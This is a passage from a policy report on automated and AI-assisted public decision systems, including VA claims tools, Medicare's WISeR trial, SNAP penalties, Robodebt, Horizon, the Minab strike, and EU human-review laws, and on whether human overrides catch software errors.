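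Employees describe the tool as less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss". It let him finish more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed or fix an error. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that a member of Congress said in July 2026 that employees had reported incorrect information from claims technologies. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), employees also said that the tool's mistakes can lead to errors, delays and refusals.

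These accounts are compatible with rising accuracy if employees usually catch the tool's mistakes, as Anderson did. But employees may have less and less time to do so. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) describes employees who can lose their jobs for missing production targets and who face less pressure over accuracy. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to approve whatever the AI has produced. This is an opponent's guess about what employees do, but it matches the predictions of models in which checking takes time or effort.

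NOTUS obtained internal figures showing that the VA refused 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year and 39% in the last three months of 2025. In those three months it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. Hurried employees may be refusing valid claims, or veterans may be filing weaker claims. The number of veterans waiting for a second review has doubled since January 2025, though more decisions would lead to more requests for review even if the quality of decisions had not changed.

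VA's accuracy figures cannot show how well employees catch the tool's errors, partly because VA checks its own work. A specialist reviews three to five random claims per employee each month. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for the inspector general, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist and that her office finds a higher error rate. Even a perfect audit of final decisions would not show how many errors came from the tool, how many of those errors employees caught, or how many new ones employees added.

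VA could measure the tool's effect on accuracy and refusal rates because it has extended the tool to one group of medical conditions after another, now covering more than 170 diagnostic codes. It could compare how these rates changed when a code got the tool with how they changed over the same period for codes that did not yet have it. This would separate the tool's effect from that of quotas and overtime, which applied to every kind of claim. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that if VA moves to generative AI, the opacity of these systems could limit its ability to detect errors (Thomas 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*).

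VA had planned to go further, with a tool that would propose the disability rating for an employee to approve, but a spokesman told The War Horse that the project was "paused indefinitely".

### Medicare pays vendors for refusals

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, traditionally paid for most treatment without asking doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the trial, private technology companies use AI to help decide whether selected treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, meet Medicare's rules.

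A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and send a bill, which a vendor reviews before Medicare pays. Regional contractors still formally approve or deny the bills, but they must follow the vendor's decision. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), government lawyers concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the contractors now have formal but not real authority.

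Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays WISeR vendors a share of the money it saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the payment for a refusal is based on average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region. CMS then applies a discount, the vendor's percentage and an adjustment for the quality of the vendor's work.

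CMS has several safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- **Clinician review.** A licensed clinician must review every refusal. One vendor, in Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, tells doctors that "No request is declined by technology alone."
- **Clawback.** A vendor is not paid for a refusal that is overturned, and CMS can take back money it has already paid.
- **One payment.** A vendor can earn only one fee per patient for each treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of processing each resubmission.
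- **Audits.** CMS checks samples of decisions. It can reduce a vendor's pay, withhold it or end the contract.

The clinicians work for companies that profit from refusals, so a useful test would measure how often they correctly reject a refusal the software has proposed.

The clawback also depends on someone contesting the refusal. If a vendor refuses a request made in advance, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. But Medicare's formal appeals process starts only when Medicare denies a bill, so to appeal, the doctor first has to treat the patient knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay. If the patient gives up and goes without treatment, there is no bill to appeal, and the vendor keeps its fee.

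The reduction for poor quality seems too small to offset this incentive. Low quality scores reduce a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the programme's current design. In a hypothetical case, a vendor paid $500 per refusal would earn $500,000 for correctly refusing 1,000 requests. If it also wrongly refused 200 and doctors got 50 of those reversed, it would be paid for 1,150 refusals, or $575,000. A 10% reduction would leave $517,500, which is still more than it would have earned by being accurate. CMS can also withhold all payment or end the contract, which is a much stronger deterrent if vendors expect CMS to do so.

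### What the WISeR records show

EFF sued for records on Medicare's AI experiment in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Vendors were supposed to answer requests within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

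A high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it thought doctors were overusing them, and some requests may have lacked the right paperwork. Measuring wrongful refusals would require independent clinicians to judge a random sample of the requests without knowing the vendor's decisions.

The records are stronger evidence that CMS launched the programme too early. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the launch, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was sensible because it protected patients from an untested system, but it meant that the programme began in Ohio without the review it was created to provide.

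CMS intervened within weeks, sending warning letters to four of the six vendors between January and March, as Lars Hanson reported in *Newsweek* (Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). New Jersey's vendor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its letters were blank or incomplete and questioned its "denial patterns". It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. The two vendors whose replies were released mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed the problems.

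The letters show that CMS could quickly notice delays and missing paperwork, which are visible without reopening a medical file, but not how many patients went without treatment they needed. Doctors quoted in EFF's records describe patients crying in pain while they waited. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, some procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete needed four to eight weeks just for approval. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, also reports complaints from doctors and patients, one of whom called the trial "horrendous". People with bad experiences are more likely to complain, but the delays also appear in the vendors' own status reports.

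In the first study of results, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises their findings for the first six months.

| Treatments | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
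|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in the programme | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for the programme but never added | −2% | +5% |

The last row makes it unlikely that doctors in the six states were cutting back on care in general, so WISeR probably reduced the use of the treatments it covered. The records included patients outside Medicare, whom the programme did not affect, so the reduction among Medicare patients may have been larger.

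It is much less clear whether patients were better or worse off. CMS cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasted, and an unnecessary back operation can injure a patient as well as cost money. If most of the procedures that patients did not get were useless, the programme did some good despite its poor start. But Neprash and Barnett could not tell which procedures would have been wasteful. The reduction in procedures was also smaller in the second quarter than in the first, perhaps because doctors learned how to fill in the forms, or because some patients were still waiting in the first quarter and were treated later. Following refused patients for a year or more would help to separate avoided waste from delayed or abandoned care.

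Congress could still stop the trial programme. GAO found in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill containing it stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

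### Food aid and the 6% threshold

The government gave private companies in Medicare a financial reason to refuse coverage, and it has since given states a financial reason to reduce one kind of error in food aid. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy groceries. States decide who qualifies, and until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. Under a budget law passed in July 2025, states that make too many payment errors must pay part of that cost from October 2027.

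| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state must pay |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

To calculate the payment error rate for SNAP, reviewers take a random sample of households that receive benefits and work out what each should have received. They add overpayments and underpayments together, ignoring small differences, and divide by the total benefits paid. In the 2024 fiscal year the national error rate was 10.93%, of which 9.26 percentage points were overpayments. Most of these errors are mistakes by applicants or caseworkers, not fraud.

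A state that pays out $1 billion a year would owe $50 million with an error rate of 6.1% and nothing with a rate of 5.9%. Cutting its rate from 9.9% to 8.1% would be a reduction nine times as large, but would not change what it owes. States just above a threshold therefore have the strongest reason to buy anything marketed as a quick way to lower their error rate, and some are turning to AI. Software can read payslips, compare them with wage records and flag cases for review before the state pays. Federal law still requires public employees hired on merit to decide who is eligible, so a person formally remains in charge.

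The billing schedule discourages careful pilots. After the first year, each state's bill depends on its error rate three years earlier, so mistakes made in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 will determine what it pays from October 2029. If a tool would bring the $1 billion state's error rate from 6.1% to 5.9%, testing it for a year before using it widely would cost the state $50 million. Much of the harm from an unreliable tool would fall on applicants, and none of that harm would be included in the state's bill.

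Fixing some of the errors that count toward the penalty also helps households. They usually have to repay an overpayment, even when the agency caused it, and underpaid households are short of food. But the payment error rate covers only people who receive benefits, so it leaves out eligible families that the state wrongly refuses or removes. Federal reviewers measure wrongful refusals separately, and that measure does not affect what a state owes.

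A state can even lower its payment error rate by losing eligible people. Suppose that 10,000 households each get $200 a month. The error rate is 4% for the 9,000 with steady incomes and 30% for the 1,000 whose earnings change from week to week, so the state's overall rate is 6.6%. If software flags the second group, caseworkers demand more documents, and half of those households drop out because they cannot produce them in time, the overall rate falls to about 5.4%. The state then avoids the charge, although it pays none of the remaining households more accurately.

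States could instead use the same software to find underpaid households, or to fetch a missing payslip so that the applicant does not have to. A state could test its tool by showing caseworkers the flags in only a random half of cases, then comparing payment errors, refusals and dropouts between the two halves. If errors fell while refusals and dropouts stayed the same, the tool would be correcting payments. If refusals and dropouts rose among eligible people, some of the apparent gain in accuracy would have come from excluding them.

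### What the programmes count

| Programme | What officials measure | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VA death benefits | Whether the software followed its rules and was right to grant | Whether the decision and letter met the law |
| VA disability claims | Waiting times and the accuracy of final decisions | Which errors came from the tool, and how many employees caught |
| WISeR | Vendors' speed and accuracy, and spending avoided | What happened to patients who gave up after a refusal |
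| SNAP | Money wrongly paid to people who receive benefits | Eligible people refused or removed, for the purpose of the penalty |

Wrong payments are easier to count than wrongful refusals because money paid out appears in an agency's accounts, while a wrongful refusal comes to light only if someone reopens the file. An agency that judges automation by its spending will therefore tend to notice when the software overpays and miss cases where the software, or an employee relying on it, wrongly refuses a claim. VA's software for death benefits limits this risk because it cannot refuse a claim. WISeR and SNAP rely on human decisions to prevent wrongful refusals, but WISeR's savings and SNAP's payment error rate do not show whether those people are catching the software's mistakes.

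Agencies could save the software's recommendation in each case before an employee or clinician acts on it. Independent reviewers could then decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the final decision. The sample should include refusals and abandoned applications. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the other two would show how often the software was wrong, how many of its errors people corrected and how many new ones they added.

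The agencies would also need to do it regularly, because outside audits are slow. The inspector general's team worked on the death benefits review from October 2024 to January 2026 and published it in April 2026, the month VA planned to move to new software.

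## Public inquiries into automated systems that were hard to stop

Governments have sometimes taken years to stop a faulty automated system, even while tribunals were overturning its decisions one at a time. Inquiry reports, judgments and audits record when officials first heard of a fault and when they acted, which gives a rough measure of the delay.

Five well-documented cases come from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain, and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas. Most of the software was simple, and few people would call it AI today. Robodebt, the Australian system, mainly divided one number by 26. Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from past data. The cases are relevant to AI because the institutions around the software did most to keep it running, for example when officials withheld legal advice or courts trusted a computer's records. It took years to stop a program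 whose arithmetic anyone could redo by hand. A complex risk score could take longer to stop because its errors are harder to demonstrate.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan | Horizon, Britain | Home care, Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it went wrong | Spread annual income evenly over the year | Risk score chose families to check, and small gaps in proof cost them the whole benefit | Spread wages evenly and treated silence as fraud | Software faults created false shortfalls | Formula left out or miscoded some illnesses |
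| Money behind it | Promised savings of over A$1 billion | Fraud team had to recover its own costs | State owed billions after a recession | Branch managers had to repay shortfalls | Limited care budget |
| First known warning | November 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, a tax office lawyer | April 2015, lawsuit | 1999, testing | 2016, lawsuit |
| Who forced a change | Federal Court | Ombudsman, press and parliament | Claimants' lawyers and federal officials | High Court, then press and Parliament | State court |
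| Harmful practice ended | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 | 2015 (prosecutions) | May 2018 |
| Time from warning to end | 5 years | 2 years 7 months | 4 months | About 16 years | About 2 years |
| People harmed | Over 500,000 | Over 40,000 parents | About 40,000 | About 1,000 convicted, thousands more lost money | Unknown share of about 8,000 |
| Compensation | Refunds of about A$750 million, plus A$112 million and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for most recognised parents | US$20.8 million in refunds and a US$20 million settlement | Over £1.2 billion by October 2025 | No general scheme |

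The dates of the first warnings are more reliable for Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, where inquiries could demand internal documents. Michigan and Arkansas held no comparable inquiry, so the table uses the dates of the first lawsuits there, though staff may have known of problems earlier. The table also shows only how long it took to end the harmful practice. Repairing the damage took far longer, especially in Michigan.

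### Income spread evenly over the year

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office gave the benefits agency only annual totals. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose someone draws benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then earns A$26,000 over the other 13. The program would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, even though the person owes nothing. The method works only for people with steady earnings, who rarely need benefits for part of a year.

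Staff had previously investigated when the two records did not match. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the mismatch, usually with old payslips. The scheme pursued overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator. Anyone who could not find the payslips, or never saw the letter, got a debt based on averaged income. Later legal advice within the government relied on the assumption that such a debt showed the person had failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints.

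The first warning came before the scheme began. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that officials set out the idea in June 2014 and that lawyers told the Department of Social Services in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the broadcaster SBS, the department did not pass this advice on. A separate department launched the scheme in 2015. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that public servants went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

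People won individual appeals, but the scheme continued. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that tribunal members ruled against the use of averaging in many cases between 2015 and 2019. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal against them, so no higher court had to make a ruling on averaging that would apply to everyone. The government could therefore keep collecting from people who did not appeal.

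The Federal Court case that ended Australia's Robodebt scheme nearly failed because the agency reduced the debt in dispute. After Deanna Amato sued over a debt of about A$2,750, the agency checked her actual earnings and cut the debt to A$1.48. Her lawyers kept the case alive by claiming interest on money the government had already taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. SBS reports that the scheme took more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The 500,000 figure probably includes people who received a debt but never paid it.

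Michigan had already made a similar mistake. MiDAS, the software its unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If the result conflicted with a claim, the program sent questions to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency could find a claimant who did not answer within ten days guilty of fraud and impose a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

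The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) links Michigan's fraud-detection software to the state's finances after the 2008 crisis, when unemployment peaked at 15.3% and the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. In August 2015, after claimants sued and federal officials began asking questions, Michigan stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. Australia was starting Robodebt at about the same time, so it could have learned from Michigan's experience before sending most of its letters.

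An early review found errors in 93% of the fraud findings it covered. A fuller review, which the agency finished in 2017, covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports a reversal rate of 85%, which applies only to the 40,195 accusations that the software made alone. The agency reversed 44% of the other 22,589, in which employees had played some part, so the overall rate was about 70%.

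The lower rate suggests that employees helped, though they may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely. Even with an employee involved, 44% of fraud accusations were wrong, which is still a very poor result. The agency could also have found the problem with little work. If it had rechecked 20 random accusations by the software in the first month, it would have expected to find about 17 mistakes.

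Victims were compensated long after the practice ended. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,200 people, or $6,250 each on average before legal fees. Fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused were included. Michigan Public (2022) explains that the settlement covered only people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date, because of a short legal deadline for suing the state. Someone who spent the first year trying to understand the accusation could therefore lose the right to damages.

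### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for childcare benefits for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model used nationality as an input, so parents without Dutch citizenship were more likely to face an investigation. Amnesty International later reported that the staff did not know why a file had scored highly. They had formal authority to override the model, but the score didn't help them judge whether the suspicion made sense.

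The tax office used the score to choose whom to check, and a strict reading of the law then caused most of the financial damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove that they had. If a family received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove it had paid only €800, the tax office would reclaim the whole €10,000. It also refused many parents a normal repayment plan because it had labelled them as deliberately or grossly at fault.

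This rule would still have ruined some families if the tax office had chosen them at random, though fewer of them would have been foreign. Wrongly flagged families would have lost much less if the office had kept the risk score but reclaimed only the unproven share. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a discriminatory model does alone. It is better evidence that a model can direct a harsh policy at the people least able to fight it.

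Parents appealed, and some took their cases to the Council of State, the country's highest court for disputes with the government. For years the court agreed with the rule and upheld the demand for full repayment, so even a parent with a good lawyer could not get it overturned. It changed its position in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

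In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo advising that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The national ombudsman also called for compensation in August 2017. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL kept asking for documents, and a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned the next month. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

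### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches and had to make up any difference between their cash and the amount Horizon showed. Faults in the software sometimes made it show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded payment anyway, and it could prosecute sub-postmasters itself for theft or false accounting.

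The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, was satisfied that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors.

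The law of evidence made the system hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement because computer records had become part of ordinary cases, and proving that every computer worked wasted time when nobody seriously doubted it. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

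To challenge the computer's figures, a sub-postmaster needed fault records that only Fujitsu and the Post Office held. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of these records before her trial in 2010. The court let the trial go ahead without them, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In a 2007 civil case, a judge required Lee Castleton to prove that his branch's accounts were wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

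Even a reliable system can make this presumption unfair. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce accounts every month and that the software gets 99.9% of them right. It would create 144 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff caused another 100, then 59% of the shortfalls would be software errors. A court that heard only that the system was 99.9% accurate would probably convict, although the defendant was more likely than not to be innocent. The probability of guilt depends on how often the software errs compared with how often people steal, and a defendant who sees only one branch's accounts cannot work that out.

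The Post Office could see all the branches, but it told many sub-postmasters that nobody else had reported such problems. A joint lawsuit by Alan Bates and 554 others brought the evidence together. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused shortfalls like theirs. Days earlier, the claimants had settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs.

More than four years after the judgment, appeals had cleared only about one in ten of the people convicted. Many did not want to face a court again. In January 2024 a television drama made the scandal front-page news, and that May Parliament bypassed the appeals process with a law that quashed the remaining convictions in England and Wales together. Ministers accepted the risk of clearing some people who really had stolen in order to clear the innocent quickly.

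By the time the Post Office responded to the first volume of the inquiry's report in October 2025, over £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people across all the schemes, according to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the final volume could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

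### Arkansas's home-care formula

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person could receive from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state began using a formula instead. A nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, and a computer program used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. The nurse could not change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

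The state argued that nurses had been inconsistent and that a formula would treat similar people alike. The aim was reasonable, and some people did gain hours. But people who lost hours could not find out why, so they had little to say at a hearing. A wrong answer to one question could move a person into a different group, and only someone who knew which answers counted could spot the error.

The errors came out when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and witnesses had to work through the calculations for the court. A software company had used a version of the formula that left out problems caused by diabetes, and it had miscoded cerebral palsy. Hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule because officials had adopted it without proper public notice. They tried to bring the formula back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked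 that too.

This ruling did not require proof of how many people had received too little care. Similarly, Amato's lawyers in Australia had to show only that an average was not a lawful basis for a debt. Lawyers can challenge a system's legal authority with one client and a few documents, but they usually need the agency's data to prove its error rate. Challenging legality is therefore a faster way to stop a system, although the agency can then pass a proper rule and run the same faulty formula.

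### Why some reversals were quicker

The British government withdrew Ofqual's algorithmic school grades in August 2020, four days after their release. Every student received a result on the same morning and could compare it with a teacher's prediction. University places depended on the grades, so families had to complain at once. Reporters could see the pattern across schools within hours.

Robodebt letters went to individual households, and most recipients had no other calculation to compare with the agency's. Many assumed they had made a mistake years earlier. Sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls had the same difficulty. The comparison suggests that governments will stop a faulty system sooner when the people it affects can recognise the error and find each other, but it rests on few cases, and exam candidates also had more public sympathy than people accused of fraud.

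Agencies could publish how many appeals they lose and on what grounds, and automatically suspend a rule once tribunals have rejected it a certain number of times. Under such a policy, Australia would have had to defend averaging in a higher court or abandon it soon after the first tribunal defeats. However, a few eccentric rulings could halt a sound programme, so the threshold would need to allow for appeals that succeed for unrelated reasons, such as late paperwork.

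### The school in Minab

Unlike a debt or a conviction, a missile strike cannot be reversed, so any override has to come before the launch. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Other reports range from 150 to 175 dead.

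US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. The Pentagon investigated the strike on the school but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, mainly for a Bloomberg investigation in September.

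*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises that account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying Bloomberg's findings, adds that one analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system not connected to that database. Like the analyst who reported the fault in the veterans' benefits software, this person saw the error in time but could not correct it.

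The claim that staff relied too much on AI concerns the final checks. According to Erfan, staff used Maven to do in minutes work that had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the school. If Erfan's account is right, they made the same kind of error as the students in the flight simulator who missed events because the computer aid did not alert them. The military had also cut its team for preventing civilian deaths in the region from ten people to one, and no specialist in that work reviewed the site.

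Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its statement and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as designed while its users believe it does more. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was feasible by the time Palantir added it, but not that the company had promised one before the strike.

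Other accounts give AI a smaller role or none. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who compiled and maintained the target lists. These sources said that the compound had probably been on a list for years and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) points to earlier disasters, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

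Those precedents show that US forces could make such mistakes without Maven, but not whether the speed of the campaign made this one more likely. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this average does not measure how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams worked at once and had chosen many of the targets in advance.

Several facts that would settle the dispute are still unknown, including whether Maven recommended the site or only displayed a target that people had already approved, how long the last reviewer looked at the file, and whether anyone asked for a comparison of satellite images. The Pentagon could probably answer most of these questions from its records. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that the regional command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent.

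Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such a check could not have helped the children in Minab, but it could still show whether other sites on the target list had records just as old. The military needed that information before the next day's strikes.

### What inquiries leave out

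Governments open inquiries into disasters, so the delays in these cases are poor evidence of how long it normally takes to stop a faulty system. A manager who cancels a bad pilot program may leave no record beyond an email. Suppose 100 agencies introduce faulty programs. Ninety notice within three months and switch them off, and the other ten take five years. The average delay is under nine months, but if only the ten long failures lead to inquiries, anyone who reads the reports will conclude that stopping a system takes five years.

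Inquiries also miss faulty systems that nobody has exposed yet, some of which may have run for longer than Robodebt. Horizon, for example, would not have appeared on any list of scandals in 2008, although it had been producing false shortfalls for nearly a decade.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An inquiry looks for the memo that turned out to be right, but the manager who received it may have had 50 others predicting problems that never came. The volume of other warnings is a weak excuse in the case of Robodebt, because lawyers' advice that a scheme is unlawful deserves an answer however many other warnings arrive. It is a stronger excuse for overlooking a single bug report among thousands. To judge whether officials ignored warnings unreasonably, an inquiry would also need to count the false alarms.

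A public register could provide a fairer sample if agencies had to enter every automated system before launch, then add the dates of the first serious complaint and any suspension or correction. Researchers could then count how many systems agencies stopped within a week, how many took a court case to stop, and how many were still running with complaints unanswered.

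## What laws on human review require and what is known of their effect

Legislators have mostly responded to the risk of faulty automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. Some laws let those affected ask for a human decision, while others require organisations to appoint someone who can overrule the software. Both kinds of law create a formal override, but there is much less evidence that it works.

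### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

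The word "solely" weakens this protection. A bank could have a clerk approve every score and then argue that Article 22 does not apply. Wilson, Swana and colleagues think in *Humanwashing* (2026) that most uses of AI probably fall outside the article, and that organisations can gain a legal advantage by describing a system as having a human in the loop. But courts can reject that description. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

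In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the bank could not have explained the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people can demand a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result.

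In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If a lender follows the score in 75% of cases, it will be harder to tell whether the lender draws strongly on it. The lender might have reached most of those decisions without the score, just as judges in Dane County usually matched recommendations they had not seen. An applicant cannot measure the score's influence, but a lender could do so by withholding the score in a random sample of applications.

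Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the rewritten article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applied after the October agreement.

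### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, whether or not anyone complains about a decision. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk AI includes systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

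These rules come closer than Article 22 to requiring an effective override, because they cover the overseer's knowledge and authority. But they set no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's flight simulator, training students about the bias did not help them notice events the computer had missed.

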